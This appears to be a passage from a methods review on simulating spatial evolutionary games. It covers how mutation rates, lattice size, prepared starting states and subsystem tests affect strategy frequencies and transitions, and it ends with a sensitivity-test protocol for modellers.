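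If mutation is rare enough, all members of a small well-mixed population play the same strategy nearly all the time, even when the game has a stable mixture, as the earlier coexistence game does at two-thirds A players.

Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2025) use mutation in both ways in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*. They study a game in which players can announce an intention to cooperate before they act, which gives eight strategies. For a well-mixed population, they assume rare mutation and use the embedded chain. For a 200×200 lattice, they run simulations with μ = 10⁻⁵ to reduce finite-size effects, citing Shen and colleagues. Defection mostly prevails in the well-mixed population, while the lattice supports a high level of cooperation over a range of conditions. An obvious reason for this difference is that players on the lattice meet only their neighbours,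 but the methods also differ in that the chain gives no weight to populations with more than one strategy, whereas up to seven strategies coexist on the lattice.

### Where the method falls short

Shen and colleagues also tried a harder game with eight strategies: cooperators, defectors, loners and five types of conditional cooperator. Conditional cooperators pay a fixed cost to monitor their group, contribute if it does not contain too many defectors, and otherwise stay out. Each type tolerates a different number of defectors. The reference results came from a 2400×2400 lattice.

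Mutation at μ = 10⁻⁶ brought the 200×200 results closer to the reference, but a gap remained. On the 50×50 lattice, no mutation rate reproduced the large-lattice frequencies. One possible reason is that mutation can restore a missing strategy, but the lattice is still too small for some of the spatial patterns that form on larger ones. Mutation also prevents absorption but not fluctuations, so strategies on a small lattice keep coming close to extinction. The deception study described earlier used a lattice of 900 sites, which is smaller than any that Shen and colleagues tested.

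Mutation also blurs exact transitions. On a large lattice without mutation, loners vanish at r = 4.6005. When mutation is added, their frequency never stays at zero, so the curve flattens near the threshold and no longer shows exactly where the transition occurs. Simulations meant to locate the transition precisely, or to measure how a frequency approaches zero, should therefore leave mutation out.

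Very rare mutation can also determine which of two strategies takes over when they would otherwise earn the same payoff. Helbing and colleagues started a 1600×1600 lattice with 60% punishing cooperators, 40% ordinary cooperators and no defectors. The two types earn the same when there is nobody to punish, so without mutation their frequencies hardly changed. With μ = 10⁻⁶, defectors occasionally appeared and spread among the ordinary cooperators, and the punishers then replaced the defectors and soon took over the lattice.

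Helbing and colleagues compare mutation to a catalyst, which speeds up a process without changing its outcome. The comparison fits their runs that began with all four strategies, where punishers won even without mutation. It does not fit the start without defectors, where mutation makes punishers almost certain to win, while neutral copying alone would give them only a 60% chance of eventually taking over.

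The most serious limitation is that Shen and colleagues found the effective rates by comparing their results with known answers, which a modeller with a new game does not have. The range of effective rates also changes with r within a single game, so modellers cannot assume that a rate such as 10⁻⁶ will work in one study because it worked in another.

### Other ways to deal with a small lattice

A larger lattice addresses the problem without changing the model, and the extra computation it needs is easy to overestimate. Shen and colleagues averaged over 100 runs at each setting. A 2000×2000 lattice has 100 times as many players as a 200×200 lattice, so one run on it requires as many updates as 100 equally long runs on the smaller one. That single run also averages over many distant regions. Small runs are easier to divide among computers, and they save the most computation when only a few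 are needed.

*Suppressing defection by increasing temptation* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2024) also combines the two methods. It uses lattices with 1,000 or 1,200 players per side and adds mutation at μ = 10⁻⁶, which gives 1 to 1.4 mutations per generation.

Another option is to prepare the starting state. From a random start, a strategy can die out in the first few generations, before the lattice has formed its usual patterns. Szabó and Hauert suggest lowering r gradually to the desired value, or starting with neighbouring strips of defectors and loners in a lattice of cooperators. This helps a scarce strategy survive the early generations, but it can still die out by chance later, so they recommend also using very large lattices.

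The prepared state can affect the result. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) compared different starting states on a 1200×1200 lattice. In one version of the game, punishers double their fines in groups where cooperators are a minority. Defectors lost their dominance at a basic fine of about 0.54 when the run started from a random mixture, and at about 0.51 when it started from 20×20 blocks, each of a single strategy. The difference persisted through runs of 10⁵ generations.

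Runs from random starts gave the same threshold with mutation at μ = 10⁻⁶ as without it. Lee and colleagues conclude that this small amount of mutation restores the independence from starting conditions that is lost when runs start from blocks. Testing that claim would require adding mutation to the runs that started from blocks, which they did not do.

Modellers can also test *subsystems*, which are subsets of strategies that can persist without the others. They let each subsystem settle into its usual pattern in a separate part of the lattice, then remove the barriers and see which pattern spreads. The simplest version uses blocks of a single strategy. In a 2024 paper, Lee and colleagues used adjacent blocks of defectors, cooperators and "smart" cooperators, who reward cooperation and punish defection at some loss to their own payoff. From how the borders moved, they found that defectors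 invade cooperators, cooperators invade smart cooperators, and smart cooperators invade defectors.

Subsystem tests show which outcome is stable and why. They work without mutation, so transitions stay sharp. The tests become laborious as the number of strategies grows. Three strategies have 7 possible subsets and eight have 255, although many subsets cannot persist. Shen and colleagues point out that the tests often need large lattices too.

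### A sensitivity test

When the right answer is unknown, Shen and colleagues recommend checking how the results depend on μ at several lattice sizes. A fuller test would also vary the starting state and the length of the runs:

1. **Mutation rate.** Run the model without mutation and then with rates from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², using at least two values per factor of ten. Look for a range over which the frequencies stay constant. The effective range for the 50×50 lattice at r = 4.6 spans only a factor of two, so a coarse search could miss it, and nobody could recognise it as a plateau without knowing the answer.
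2. **Lattice size.** Repeat the runs with, for example, 100, 200 and 400 players per side. At a given μ on the plateau, the frequencies should not change as N grows, and the plateau should extend to lower mutation rates.
3. **Starting state.** Extend the earlier comparison of uniform starts to a random mixture and large blocks of each strategy, all with the same mutation rate.
4. **Run length.** Allow time for many mutations to each strategy. At μ = 10⁻⁷, a 200×200 lattice has only about 20 mutations in the 5,000 generations over which Shen and colleagues averaged. Doubling the run should leave the averages unchanged.

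A plateau in the strategy frequencies doesn't by itself show that a small lattice is behaving like a large one, because the frequencies also become constant in the rare-mutation limit if the runs are long enough. The modeller should therefore also record how often each strategy is absent. On a plateau that matches the large lattice, all the strategies that coexist there are present nearly all the time, whereas in the rare-mutation limit the small lattice is nearly always occupied by a single strategy.

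Researchers must also distinguish strategies that persist by themselves from those that only mutation maintains. Lee and colleagues (2024) do not count a strategy as viable if its frequency is proportional to the mutation rate μ. If reducing μ tenfold also reduces a strategy's frequency about tenfold, the strategy is present only because of mutation.

Suppose the modeller uses two mutation rates per factor of ten, the three lattice sizes above and three starting states. One run at each setting with mutation then takes about as many updates as two equally long runs on a 2000×2000 lattice. Repeated runs require more updates, but the modeller can concentrate them near suspected thresholds, where small lattices are least reliable. If no plateau appears, or its level keeps changing with N, mutation has not solved the problem, and the modeller needs a larger lattice or subsystem tests.
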